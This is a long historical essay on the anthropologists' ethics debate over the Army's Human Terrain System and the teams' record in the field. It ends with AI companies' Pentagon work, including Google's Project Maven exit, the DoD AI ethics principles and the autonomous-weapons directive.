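In early October 2007 the program became national news. On October 10 the commission advised the board not to let journalists or angry members pressure it into acting before the facts were known. Nine days later, expecting the members to act soon, the commission suggested a narrow statement on the program's ethics and supplied a draft.

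The board published its statement on the Human Terrain System project (2007) on October 31. It gave five concerns:

1. Anthropologists working as military contractors in a war zone could not always make clear who they were and what they were doing.
2. Their duties to their military unit might conflict with their duty not to harm the people they studied.
3. People in a war zone could not easily refuse to talk to them.
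4. Commanders might use their information to select targets.
5. The program could endanger other anthropologists, and the people those anthropologists studied, by linking the discipline with the American military.

The board concluded that the program was likely to lead anthropologists to violate the ethics code, and called the program "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise". It thought that anthropologists were obliged to help improve American policy, but wanted them to do so by publishing what they knew and joining public debate.

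The statement also described the war as a denial of human rights based on faulty intelligence and "undemocratic principles". The commission held that anthropologists should not let their opinion of a war decide whether work for the military was ethical. Officials could fairly reply that voters and their representatives decide whether to fight, and that anthropologists have no special authority on that. None of the board's five concerns depended on the war being wrong, so the remark added little to its argument and made it easier for opponents to dismiss the statement as politics.

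### The commission's 2007 report

Peacock and colleagues finished their report four days after the board's statement. They neither opposed work with the military nor encouraged anthropologists to seek it. They thought a single answer made little sense, because "engagement" could mean anything from teaching a class to joining a combat unit. The ethical questions depended on who paid for the work, who learned of the results, whom the anthropologist studied and what the sponsor meant to do.

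They illustrated this with two projects. In one, an anthropologist helps special forces bring medical supplies to a remote Afghan town but is not allowed to publish an account of it. In the other, an anthropologist advises on how to infiltrate local institutions in a combat zone to disrupt terrorist networks. The first project is secret from other scholars but not from the townspeople, so it mainly raises questions about academic openness. The second could use the anthropologist's knowledge against the people it came from.

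| Work an anthropologist might take on | The commission's advice |
|---|---|
| Teach soldiers about a culture before they deploy | Acceptable if it follows the ethics code |
| Study the military as an organization | Acceptable, but negotiate the right to publish first |
| Advise on protecting cultural sites in wartime | Acceptable if done openly and within the code |
| Join a Human Terrain team | Unlikely to satisfy the code; decline if its requirements are not met |

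The report makes a serious case for taking part in some of this work. It mentions several anthropologists, mostly European, who had worked with peacekeeping forces, and says such expertise could make violent encounters less likely. It also argues that anthropologists who avoid powerful institutions never learn how those institutions work and give up the chance to challenge them directly.

But they warned newcomers not to overestimate their influence. Alexander Leighton, a social scientist who worked for two American agencies during the Second World War, came away thinking that administrators use social science as a drunk uses a lamppost, "for support rather than illumination".

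The board received the report from the commission (CEAUSSIC) at the AAA's annual meeting on November 28 and invited comments on a blog, *CEAUSSIC Report to AAA Executive Board* (2007).

### How the work could go wrong

Anthropologists normally tell the people they interview who is paying for the research, what will happen to their answers, and that they can refuse. Suppose a researcher does all this at a farmer's house in Afghanistan, but arrives armed and in fatigues with a convoy of soldiers. The farmer may not be able to tell the researcher from the soldiers, and doesn't know what would happen if he refused. He may agree to talk out of fear.

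Peacock and colleagues noted that team members were open about working for the military, and did not accuse them of deception. They argued that consent could fail even when the researcher was honest and kind. The researcher might also be unable to explain the risks because they did not know who would eventually read the answers.

That uncertainty leads to the problem of targeting. One conversation might reveal which elder can settle a water dispute and which family is sheltering insurgents. A commander could use the first fact to avoid a fight and the second to plan a raid. The commission warned about collecting names and other personal details where the military might be choosing targets.

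McFate and Fondacaro answered that a report on Afghan property law or the tribes of Mosul would generally be useless for lethal targeting, and that intelligence units could read published anthropology anyway. Kathleen Reedy, a social scientist who served on teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, said she could protect her sources because she controlled her data until she distributed it. This was a real safeguard, but it depended on her guessing correctly which information was dangerous, and it ended when she handed over the report. The psychologist in Lepora and Millum's example who records a prisoner's fear of spiders has the same problem.

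The program's place in the Army made the worry harder to dismiss. The program belonged to an intelligence office within the training command, and a senior Pentagon intelligence official oversaw it. McFate and Fondacaro explained that few other senior officials were interested in it, and that the training command had no authority to produce intelligence. They quoted critics who still saw a "significant likelihood" that military intelligence would use the teams' data, whether or not anyone intended it.

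Working for contractors added another pressure. The commission had observed that consultants who live entirely on fees must seek their next job from the same organizations, while a professor has a salary to fall back on. An anthropologist on a Human Terrain team also owed duties to both the soldiers and the local people, who might be fighting each other. An anthropologist could quit, but that might not stop the work, because the contractor could send a replacement.

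The Human Terrain teams had no independent ethics review, which might have caught some of these problems in advance. American universities have institutional review boards, which examine research on people before it begins and can require changes or refuse permission. Researchers often find these boards a nuisance, but the commission thought anthropologists doing military work might welcome one, because they could point to its rules when a sponsor asked for too much.

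A team member in Afghanistan, who had a doctorate and had been shot at repeatedly, questioned whether the work was research and described it as "fairly generic data collection". McFate and Fondacaro replied that when they built the program they could call such work either intelligence or social science, and they chose social science. Because they chose that name, the AAA could reasonably ask why the program lacked the usual protections for research participants.

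### The pledge and the 2009 report

Some anthropologists wanted a firmer refusal than the commission had offered. In 2007 a group that included Price and Roberto González formed the Network of Concerned Anthropologists and asked colleagues to sign a pledge not to take part in counterinsurgency work. Unlike the commission's case-by-case advice, the pledge gave signers a simple rule they could apply before any recruiter contacted them, but it bound only those who signed.

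The commission meanwhile spent about a year on a second study, of the Human Terrain System itself. Its chair, Robert Albro, told ASIS International (2010), in *Anthropology and the Army*, that it had conducted dozens of interviews with current and former participants in the program, especially team members. The interviews covered training, relations with the military, and how the teams collected and stored data.

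The commission presented its results in December 2009. It found that the Army expected the teams to do research, collect intelligence and serve as a tool of counterinsurgency, and it judged these goals irreconcilable. In its central finding, quoted in Circling the Lion's Den (2009), a blog on Afghanistan, the commission said that military missions determined what the teams investigated, that nobody outside reviewed the work, and that the teams collected data in a war, in a potentially coercive setting and as part of counterinsurgency. It concluded that work done under those conditions "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology".

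This was a stricter judgment than in 2007, when the commission had left the decision to the individual. It now wanted the AAA to tell job seekers plainly that the program was incompatible with the discipline's ethics, though it still did not reject all work with the military. Menzies found the subject less prominent at that year's meeting than at earlier ones, because most anthropologists seemed to have made up their minds.

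### The charge that the AAA lacked evidence

Michael Davies, who helped write a National Defense University study of the teams, thought the AAA's leading critics of the program had made up their minds too early. In *Institutional Failure*, Davies (2016) accused them of ignoring evidence and failing "basic academic standards". He called the commission's 2009 report "not credible", partly because some of its own members had openly discussed their biases.

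Some evidence supports this. The board condemned the program in 2007 while admitting that the commission had not studied it systematically. In the later book *Anthropologists in the SecurityScape*, members of the commission recalled an AAA debate so polarized that civil discussion was nearly impossible, and so focused on the Human Terrain System that it neglected other security work. Davies also cites a chapter by Carolyn Fluehr-Lobban, a member of the commission, and George Lucas, with the phrase "no white hats or black hats" in its title.

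Davies's criticism is most persuasive against claims that the teams harmed people, because those claims need evidence from the field. In 2007 the board had identified a risk of targeting but had not shown that it had happened. His criticism is weaker against the 2009 report, which drew on interviews with many people from the program. It also does little to answer objections to the program's design, since no casualty count is needed to establish whether an outside body reviewed the research. Davies accepted that the published defenses covered only "a small sample" and called for a fuller study of the ethics.

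Some former insiders resented the critics. Ryan Evans (2015), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of the Human Terrain System*, called the program's basic idea "simple and promising" and mocked anthropologists for celebrating its end. As his title suggests, he did not think the Army had carried it out well.

### Who took the jobs

The program had few anthropologists from the beginning. On October 10, 2007, three weeks before the board's statement, the commission knew of very few who were gathering data in the field for the military. By 2009 the program had 27 teams, 21 of them in Iraq, and employed 417 people, including office staff and trainees. Circling the Lion's Den quotes figures showing that 49 of them had doctorates in any subject and 135 had master's degrees. Only a handful of the staff were anthropologists.

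The rest had very mixed backgrounds. *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (González, 2015) describes a staff ranging from career academics to retired Special Forces soldiers. Clifton Green, who managed human resources for the program, recalled that recruiters often hired people without an interview. High pay and low standards attracted what he called, in *Turnaround* (2015), a "peculiar mix" of excellent people, wholly unqualified people and everyone in between. Davies, who defended the program, agreed that early hiring was bad and blamed contractors, especially BAE Systems, for supplying "warm bodies" to meet their obligations.

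The AAA's position cannot explain all of this. Central Command had ordered the jump to 26 teams months before the board's statement, and the founders had to find hundreds of people quickly. Anthropologists had also distrusted military work for decades. The statement, the pledge and the 2009 advice to job seekers probably kept some qualified people away, but nobody knows how many.

The Army could easily fill its teams without anthropologists because it had never required them. The job called for a social scientist, and in practice the program accepted people with many kinds of training. Anthropologists' refusal to take part therefore gave the Army little reason to change the rules.

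In October 2007 the commission urged talks with the program's managers and suggested agreeing with the Pentagon not to call such work "anthropology". Two years later it was still warning against letting the program define "anthropology" within the Pentagon, according to the website of the documentary *Human Terrain*. The teams still had no outside ethics review. The Army eventually made the contractors government employees, and the program's founders revised the training, which they attributed to the teams' experience in the field. Nothing suggests that the AAA's objections caused either change.

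The American Anthropological Association withheld its approval, so the Pentagon could not cite anthropologists' support as it had cited psychologists' support when it chose psychologists to advise interrogators. Anthropologists approached by recruiters also had a published explanation of why to say no. This mattered for the profession's reputation and its members' consciences, but it did not slow the Human Terrain System. By 2010 the program had more than 500 staff and a budget of $150 million a year, and the Army had made it permanent.

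Anthropologists' refusal to take part may also have harmed Iraqis and Afghans. The teams were going to question them anyway, and an experienced fieldworker might have left out a name that an untrained recruit wrote down. Lepora and Millum use the same reasoning to argue that a surgeon may assist at an amputation that the state will carry out regardless. It is less convincing here, because a surgeon clearly reduces the prisoner's pain, while a skilled interviewer might protect people or get them to reveal more.

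## 2007 to 2014: what the Human Terrain teams changed in the field

The anthropologists who refused to join the Human Terrain System did little to slow it and, in its supporters' view, missed a chance to prevent violence. The supporters' best-known evidence came from Colonel Martin Schweitzer, whose brigade of some 3,000 in eastern Afghanistan received the first team, of about five people, in February 2007. He told Congress that the brigade had used the team's advice to cut its combat operations by 60 to 70 percent.

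### Where the 60 to 70 percent came from

An earlier version of the figure appeared in the *New York Times* in October 2007. History News Network's *U.S. Army enlists anthropology in war zones* reprints part of the article, in which Schweitzer compared the periods before and after the team arrived and said combat operations had fallen by 60 percent. In April 2008, ten days after coming home, Schweitzer (2008) gave Congress the higher figure in *Statement of Colonel Martin P. Schweitzer*. This time he said the brigade had reduced the number of operations "that otherwise would have occurred", which compares the actual number with what he believed it would have been. He also believed the brigade would have lost twice as many lives without the team.

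Schweitzer gave no count of operations for either comparison and did not define "kinetic operations", the military's term for those that rely on force. The definition matters because the same event could be counted as a combat operation or as a conversation. For example, a photograph that González published shows a team member, Major Robert Holbert, drinking tea and taking notes with school administrators in June 2007, while soldiers sealed off and searched the town of Nani.

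Another problem with the comparison over time is that the brigade took over the area in early 2007, about when the team arrived, so it had almost no record of operating there without one. Schweitzer may have been comparing it with the previous brigade, but in that case the commander and the soldiers had changed too.

Within weeks, the sociologist Tony Waters (2008) objected in *Message to HTS Anthropologists* that a decline could have other causes, including bad weather, poor crops, better intelligence and a change of strategy by either side. American strategy was indeed changing. Fawcett (2009), an Army major, explains in *Cultural Understanding in Counterinsurgency* that the military created the teams after it had begun to treat winning over the population as the center of its effort. A brigade might therefore have used less force even without a team. Pacific Standard's *Social Scientists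 Under Fire* shows the extent of the change eight years into the Afghan war. In two weeks with an American squadron in Baraki Barak, its reporter saw one 20-minute firefight and many quiet walks through villages.

Seasonal changes in fighting, which Waters lists as a possible cause of the decline, probably strengthen Schweitzer's case. Fighting in Afghanistan usually increases after the winter, so a decline between February and October would be more impressive than one over the following winter.

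Waters also suggested that the Army could have checked whether combat operations fell faster in Schweitzer's area than in areas where brigades had no team. He suspected that the military already had the numbers. None of the later assessments appears to have made this comparison.

### A village search and the mullahs of Ghazni

Schweitzer's examples are more useful than his percentage. One of his company commanders said that without the team he would have surrounded a village, gathered the elders and made them show him their weapons, and his soldiers would have taken the weapons of anyone who refused. The team helped him understand his alternatives. If the commander's account is accurate, the team's advice was a constraint, because it changed what soldiers did to villagers.

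The main example came from Ghazni Province, where the Taliban had been attacking for five years despite a determined effort to win over the village elders. The team questioned the use of force and pointed out that the mullahs held the real power, while most of the elders supported the Taliban. The brigade began talking to the mullahs instead, and 28 days passed without shooting. The brigade also captured 80 Afghan members of the Taliban and 32 foreign fighters.

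Schweitzer counted both results as successes, and by the Army's standards they were. The same advice reduced the fighting and helped the brigade catch 112 people. The team had not chosen those people as targets, and Schweitzer told Congress that his own staff did all the targeting. An anthropologist who joined to restrain the Army might be pleased with the 28 quiet days but uneasy about the captures.

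He was more cautious about the team's political effect. He estimated that the number of districts supporting the Afghan government had risen from 19 to 72 out of 86, but credited the team with only "some of that change." His praise still helped the program expand. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had authorized another $40 million for it by the fall of 2007.

### What the commanders said

Congress asked for an independent assessment of the teams in late 2009 or early 2010. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works mainly for the military, delivered it in November 2010. Researchers at West Point, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the National Defense University (NDU) also studied the teams. Michael Davies, who wrote the NDU study with Christopher Lamb and others, summarized the results in E-International Relations in 2013.

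| Assessment | Evidence | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| West Point faculty, 2008 | Interviews in Iraq with commanders who had teams and some who did not | Commanders valued the teams and their different perspective |
| Army investigation, 2010 | Sworn statements about events since 2006 | Serious misconduct among the staff; one brigade commander called his team "of little value" |
| Center for Naval Analyses, 2010 | Interviews with commanders; data on staff members' degrees | A majority of commanders valued their teams; very few staff were anthropologists |
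| Institute for Defense Analyses, 2011 | Interviews with 19 commanders, the largest group in any of the studies | A majority valued their teams |
| NDU, 2013 | Interviews with nine commanders and with team members, plus the earlier studies; early years in Afghanistan only | Most commanders thought their teams effective, but quality varied greatly |

The agreement among the four interview studies is real evidence that most commanders liked having a team. *Army Shuts Down HTS Cultural Awareness Program*, an article on the military news site SOFREP, puts the share at 95 percent but does not name the survey. It is harder to establish whether commanders used less force. In *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, the historian Brian Price (2017) reports that commanders in those studies said they had. He thinks the teams were valuable but concedes that their contributions are "difficult to quantify".

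A commander can be satisfied with a team for reasons unrelated to restraint. An officer who led a reconstruction team told Schweitzer that the Human Terrain team saved him 10 to 20 hours per village by telling him whom to talk to. Another commander might be pleased because better local knowledge led to more arrests. Commanders also knew that General David Petraeus, the Army's leading expert on counterinsurgency, supported the program.

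Davies reports that team members rated their own teams' effectiveness much lower than commanders did. They had reason to defend their work, so their doubts deserve some weight. But they may have been judging themselves against what they had hoped to do, while commanders were grateful for any help.

Some of the studies were also less independent than others. West Point faculty wrote theirs for the intelligence office that ran the program. That office cooperated little with the Center for Naval Analyses and not at all with the NDU researchers. The contractor behind NSI's *National Security Project* says that, for the Human Terrain System, it advised the program's manager, helped oversee the software, supported training and served on the assessment team. A company in that position would have found it awkward to report that the program did not work.

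The NDU study's bluntest conclusion is that the teams "collectively were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort". *USA Today* quoted this as evidence of failure. Davies objected that the newspaper had ignored the favorable findings and that the criticism applied mainly to the Pentagon and the Army, which had never properly adopted the methods the teams were supposed to support. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help the case for taking part, because good advice to individual brigades could not change how the Army fought if the Army as a whole was not listening.

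### Advice that changed a practice

The NDU researchers did find cases of units stopping a practice because of a team's research. One team member traced a network of irrigation workers that a district's economy depended on, and persuaded the soldiers to stop interfering with the irrigation. Another found that a base was buying so much material locally that prices had soared, and people thought the Americans were trying to starve them. Davies says both discoveries led to new procedures across the command.

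Steve Fondacaro, one of the program's founders, gave ASIS International an example from Iraq. Before a provincial election, bombings increased in an area whose Sunni residents felt shut out because most polling stations were in the Shia south. The team suggested that the provincial government pay for buses to the polls. The government did, and Fondacaro said election day passed without violence.

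In Khost, the first team noticed that an unusually large number of widows depended on their sons for money, and that the sons were joining the insurgents to earn it. Soldiers set up job training for the widows.

These cases are better evidence of influence than the interviews, because each includes a problem, a recommendation and a change. They also fit McFate's original argument that soldiers do harm through ignorance. The soldiers did not want to starve anyone, so they had no reason to resist the advice. The cases do not show what happened when a commander understood the consequences and wanted to go ahead anyway. The program's staff and defenders also chose which cases to report, and nobody has published a list of the recommendations that commanders ignored.

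### When the Marines wanted targets

The program's promise to stay out of targeting was harder to keep in Helmand Province in the fall of 2009. The Marines were preparing to invade Marja, a Taliban-controlled farming area, and an officer asked the local Human Terrain team to collect information for the operation. Steve Lacy, the team's leader, had found that the Marines took little interest in his team unless it met their immediate needs.

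On September 30 Lacy filed a report on an interview with an Afghan police sergeant from Marja. According to Newsweek, the report included map coordinates for a house and a gas station that insurgents used, the name of a Taliban commander, and another commander's radio call sign. The sergeant said the named commander had turned the sergeant's house into a bomb factory.

The sergeant presumably wanted the Marines to have this information, and some of it could have protected civilians as well as soldiers. He had also pointed out a minefield, a bridge rigged with explosives, a school and several mosques. But the AAA's board had warned in October 2007 that commanders might use the teams' information to select targets, which the founders' promise was meant to prevent. Lacy said the Marines had trouble telling cultural information from intelligence: "To them, it's all the same stuff, and in a way,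 it is."

Davies says that other teams refused when their commanders demanded help with targeting. He adds that only a tiny minority of commanders valued cultural knowledge solely as a way to find insurgents. So some teams kept to the limit on targeting work, but at least one did not. Whether a team did so depended on its leader, who had to live on the base with the people he was refusing.

Burney and Leso knew that interrogators would read their memo, but Human Terrain teams sometimes lost control of information they had collected for another purpose. A social scientist in Helmand wrote a report on sexual behavior among Pashtun men, and a Marine intelligence sergeant used it to shame a young man he was questioning.

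### Training in a mini-mall

Recruits trained for four to five months in the basement of a mini-mall in Leavenworth, Kansas. The reporter Vanessa Gezari, who published her account in Newsweek in 2013, visited in February 2009 and watched them practice interviewing mall walkers and a woman who made smoothies at a gym. They took courses on Iraq or Afghanistan, but few had worked in either country. Until at least late 2010, they received no firearms training, and their only survival training was a short medical course. Neither the program nor the Army had taught one team's psychologist to use the assault rifle he carried.

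Soldiers called the team members cultural experts, but Gezari concluded that about half of those she met over 18 months should never have been in Afghanistan. One newly arrived social scientist heard that the Taliban left threatening letters in villages at night and asked why they didn't use the mailbox. Another member, a former Marine, did not know what a Hazara was, though the Hazaras are one of Afghanistan's main ethnic groups. A year later he wrote to Gezari that he had learned a great deal.

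Poor training could harm Afghans as well as waste money. On one visit near a Marine base, a social scientist with brief first-aid training told a family that she was "a medic, a nurse". She gave a cream for sore joints to a woman who had constant pain after ten births, then asked about her embroidery and the radio programs she liked. The social scientist evidently meant to be kind, but the family had asked for medical help and answered her questions believing she could provide it.

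Staff complained about one another as well as about the training. The Army's investigators found some evidence of sexual harassment, and staff also accused one another of racism and false timesheets. Some of the timesheet disputes came from honest confusion, because nobody had settled whether an hour at the gym or asleep on patrol counted as work. One team leader tried to enforce the limits on hours so rigidly that he kept his team out of meetings and off missions, until the brigade commander demanded that the program remove him from the base. A few years later the program sent him back to Afghanistan to lead another team. Its members wrote a 17-page critique of him, and afterward they quit or the program reassigned them.

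The program did improve, which Green, its human resources manager, credits to stricter hiring and new managers. Green found that dismissals for misconduct or poor performance had fallen greatly by 2013, when the American war in Afghanistan was winding down.

### Three deaths and a killing

Three of the program's social scientists were killed in attacks within nine months. A roadside bomb killed Michael Bhatia in Khost in May 2008. In June a bomb in a council building in Baghdad killed Nicole Suveges. That November, in the Maiwand district of southern Afghanistan, Paula Loyd was asking a man named Abdul Salam about the price of fuel when he poured fuel over her and set her on fire. She died of her burns in January 2009.

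Salam ran, but soldiers and Loyd's teammate Don Ayala caught him and bound his hands. When Ayala heard how badly Loyd had been burned, he shot Salam in the head. American prosecutors charged Ayala with murder, and he pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. In May 2009 a federal judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a fine.

A member of a program meant to reduce violence had killed a prisoner who could no longer hurt anyone. This was one man's crime, committed minutes after an attack on a friend, so it is weak evidence of how the teams normally behaved. But it shows that their civilian status gave prisoners no special protection. A court dealt with the killing under ordinary criminal law, which the program had not helped write.

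Critics had worried that Afghans could not freely consent to talk to a researcher who arrived with soldiers, because refusing might be unsafe. Loyd's killing showed why researchers needed the soldiers, so sending researchers out alone was not an easy fix.

### Cost and closure

By 2012 the Human Terrain System had cost more than $600 million. Brian Price puts the total as high as $800 million over seven years. The program's teams left Iraq as American forces withdrew, and by 2013 only 14 remained in Afghanistan. The last of them stopped work in September 2014. The Army did not announce the closure, and the public learned of it only in June 2015.

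Davies disputes the common assumption that scandal ended the program, pointing out that the worst misconduct dated from before 2011 and that the Army kept the teams for years afterward. An Army spokesman said commanders in Afghanistan, where the American combat mission had ended, no longer needed the teams. Gary Phillips, a senior official in the command that had run the program, also said there was no further demand for them after September 2014.

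Brian Price agrees about the withdrawal but gives more weight to budget cuts and the program's critics. Newspaper reports, hostile anthropologists and their allies in Congress had kept the program on the defensive almost from the start. This may help explain why its managers, who had been trying since at least 2012, could not move it to another part of the military. A proposal for a team in the Pacific never got funding. The Army brought the teams home because the war ended, but that doesn't fully explain why it kept none for the next war.

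Ethics seems to have played little direct part in the program's end. The Army kept paying for it for almost five years after the AAA's commission judged it incompatible with anthropology. Phillips said that his command should never again send social scientists to the battlefield, but his reason was that it lacked the staff and systems to manage them. A small office remained at Fort Leavenworth to answer units' questions about foreign cultures. Working from a distance removed the problem of interviewing frightened people beside armed soldiers, although nobody in charge gave this as the reason for the change.

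### Teaching soldiers instead

Some officers had wanted a different approach from the beginning. In *All our eggs in a broken basket* (2009), Connable, a Marine major who spoke Arabic and had served in Iraq, argued that the military should improve its own cultural training and intelligence. He thought ordinary troops could learn what they needed and that the teams were taking money from that effort. Fondacaro replied that this was like giving soldiers medical training and expecting them to replace physicians. Fawcett thought the Army needed both the teams and better training.

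The military services hired more scholars to teach. The Marine Corps opened a center for cultural training, and the anthropologist Paula Holmes-Eber helped write its textbook, *Operational Culture for the Warfighter*. The Army placed culture advisers in its schools to add material on culture to existing courses, and it preferred advisers with doctorates in social or behavioral science.

Teaching avoids most of the objections to the Human Terrain System, because an instructor in Virginia does not have to question Afghan villagers and anyone can read and criticize the textbook. An officer who has learned that a black flag can be a religious symbol may decide not to raid a house, even with no adviser nearby. But the instructor never finds out about that decision, and measuring the effect of a lecture several years later is nearly impossible, when it was already difficult to measure the effect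 of a team attached to one brigade.

### A list of places not to bomb

Archaeologists had more visible results with a much narrower task. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, McGuire Gibson of the University of Chicago and other scholars gave the Pentagon the locations of thousands of ancient sites so that planners could avoid bombing them. The air campaign did little damage to those sites.

When NATO began bombing Libya in 2011, archaeologists again compiled lists. Libyan forces had parked radar vehicles beside a Roman building at Ras Almargeb. NATO destroyed the vehicles, and heritage experts who visited that fall found only minor damage to the building.

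The 1954 Hague Convention supported this advice. It forbids armies to attack important cultural property unless military necessity absolutely requires it. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 2009, but its forces already accepted the basic rule. The archaeologists supplied the coordinates pilots needed to obey that rule, and did not have to persuade the Pentagon to adopt a new one.

The work also posed less risk to the people it concerned, because an officer cannot use the location of a Roman fort to work out which family is sheltering insurgents. Afterward, anyone with a satellite image or permission to visit could check whether the fort was still standing, while nobody could check Schweitzer's canceled operations this way. Even so, NATO's planners might have spared Ras Almargeb without a list, since they could see the building too.

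Even this success was limited to bombing. Gibson and his colleagues had also warned the Pentagon about looters, but American troops did not secure the Iraq Museum in Baghdad in time, and thieves took thousands of objects in April 2003. Later, American and Polish forces ran a base in the ruins of Babylon, where they dug trenches and drove heavy vehicles over ancient pavement. Keeping a bomb away from a ruin usually meant moving an aim point, but guarding the museum would have taken soldiers from other work, and sparing Babylon would have meant putting the base somewhere else.

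## 2018 to 2025: AI researchers and companies enter defense work

Anthropologists had little leverage over the Human Terrain System because the Army could fill its teams without them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees wanted the company to stop helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage. They had reason to think they were harder to replace than the anthropologists, because Google was one of the world's leading AI companies. Google gave up the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but other companies took over the work. By mid-2025 Google had dropped the promise, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all held Pentagon AI contracts.

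### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It planned to use software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google joined that September, and the news site Gizmodo revealed its role the following March. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Many employees remained worried because a reviewer could use a flagged image to choose a target.

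More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), they wanted Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They also warned that the work would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. More than 1,000 AI researchers supported them in an open letter, and about a dozen employees resigned.

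On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 with "no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, 2018). Hirschman expected voice to work in cases like this. The signers were a small part of Google's workforce, but skilled AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, so the company had to take their complaints seriously.

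Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy secretary of defense, thought they were wrong. He said the same analysis might save hundreds of American soldiers, allies or innocent civilians. He also objected that Google was doing AI research in China while refusing to help its own country's military.

Maven continued after Google left. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already supplied American intelligence agencies, took on much of the work, and Amazon, Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril had parts of it. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon may have lost some time when Google left, but other companies replaced it, and nothing suggests that they asked for stricter limits.

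### How long Google's pledge lasted

The protest had more effect on Google than on the Pentagon. Within a week of Greene's announcement, Pichai published a list of AI applications that Google would not pursue. According to DatacenterDynamics, the main entry covered weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. Google also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

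Google pledged less than the employees had asked for. Pichai said the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge might not even have covered Maven, because Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to sort video.

Google's pledge affected some decisions. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the pledge may not have been decisive. In 2022 Google won a share of the successor contract.

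*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the pledge was still on Google's website on January 30, 2025. Google removed it on February 4, after six years and eight months. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained that AI had changed rapidly since 2018. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes their other main reason: "We believe democracies should lead in AI development". This is an argument from national defense, and Manyika and Hassabis were not claiming that working with the Pentagon would let Google restrain it.

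Google replaced the pledge with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. The privacy group EPIC called the new language vague in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The new promise is harder to enforce, because employees can more easily tell whether their company makes weapons than whether its oversight is appropriate.

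When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders, including Hassabis, reportedly secured a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, but the contracts continued. After Google signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the staff's leverage now appeared limited. One likely reason is that most of Google's main American competitors also worked with the military by then, so employees who wanted to leave in protest had fewer places to go.

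### Outside experts write principles for the Pentagon

In July 2018, a month after Google's decision, the Defense Innovation Board began working on AI ethics at the Pentagon's request. The board was an outside advisory panel of technology executives and academics. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had run Google and was still a director of its parent company. Michael McQuade, who oversaw research at Carnegie Mellon University, led the project, and Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, helped write the report.

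They consulted more than 100 experts over 15 months and held public sessions at universities. This was a much more open process than the one the American Psychological Association had used in 2005. The board recommended five principles in October 2019, and the Pentagon adopted a slightly different version in February 2020. Tech Brew (2020) gives a short summary. Applied to software that looks for vehicles in drone video, they mean roughly this:

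| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain answerable for what the software does |
| Equitable | Developers try to reduce unintended bias, such as a tendency to label one region's farm trucks as military |
| Traceable | Engineers can examine the data and methods behind a result |
| Reliable | The software has a defined use, and testers check that it works for that use |
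| Governable | Operators can switch it off if it behaves in ways nobody intended |

A military would want most of these principles anyway, because unreliable software is as dangerous to its own soldiers as to anyone else. The principle about judgment calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but Pentagon policy had already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had helped write the researchers' letter about Maven, told the Associated Press that "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. She worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project".

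The Pentagon also softened the last principle. The board had wanted operators to be able to shut down systems that showed "unintended escalatory" behavior, but the Pentagon's version mentions only unintended behavior. Both versions would cover a drone that starts firing at the wrong time. Under the board's wording, engineers would also have had to think about how their software might widen a war.

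The principles still gave people inside the Pentagon something to cite when they asked for more testing or clearer records. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them in a 2021 memo to the whole department. But in January 2026, under new leadership, the Pentagon promised in a new AI strategy to eliminate "blockers", which according to Defense One (2026) included "responsible AI" and ethical considerations. The Pentagon does not seem to have formally withdrawn the 2020 principles, and one of its websites still carried Lopez (2020), *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, in June 2026. But an employee who cites them today can expect much less support from the department's leaders.

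### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has had more practical effect because it sets up a procedure. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, led the group that drafted the directive in 2012. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who had studied such weapons for years, oversaw the 2023 revision after taking a job at the Pentagon.

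Horowitz did not present the revision as a new limit. He called it "not a major policy change" and said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. It requires several things instead:

1. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.
2. Testers must check that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it.
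3. The weapon must stay within limits of time and place set by its operators, and must stop or ask for instructions if it cannot.
4. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them.

Cyber weapons and some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military urgently needs a weapon. The 2023 version also requires AI in weapons to follow the 2020 principles, which made those principles part of a procedure that weapons developers had to go through.

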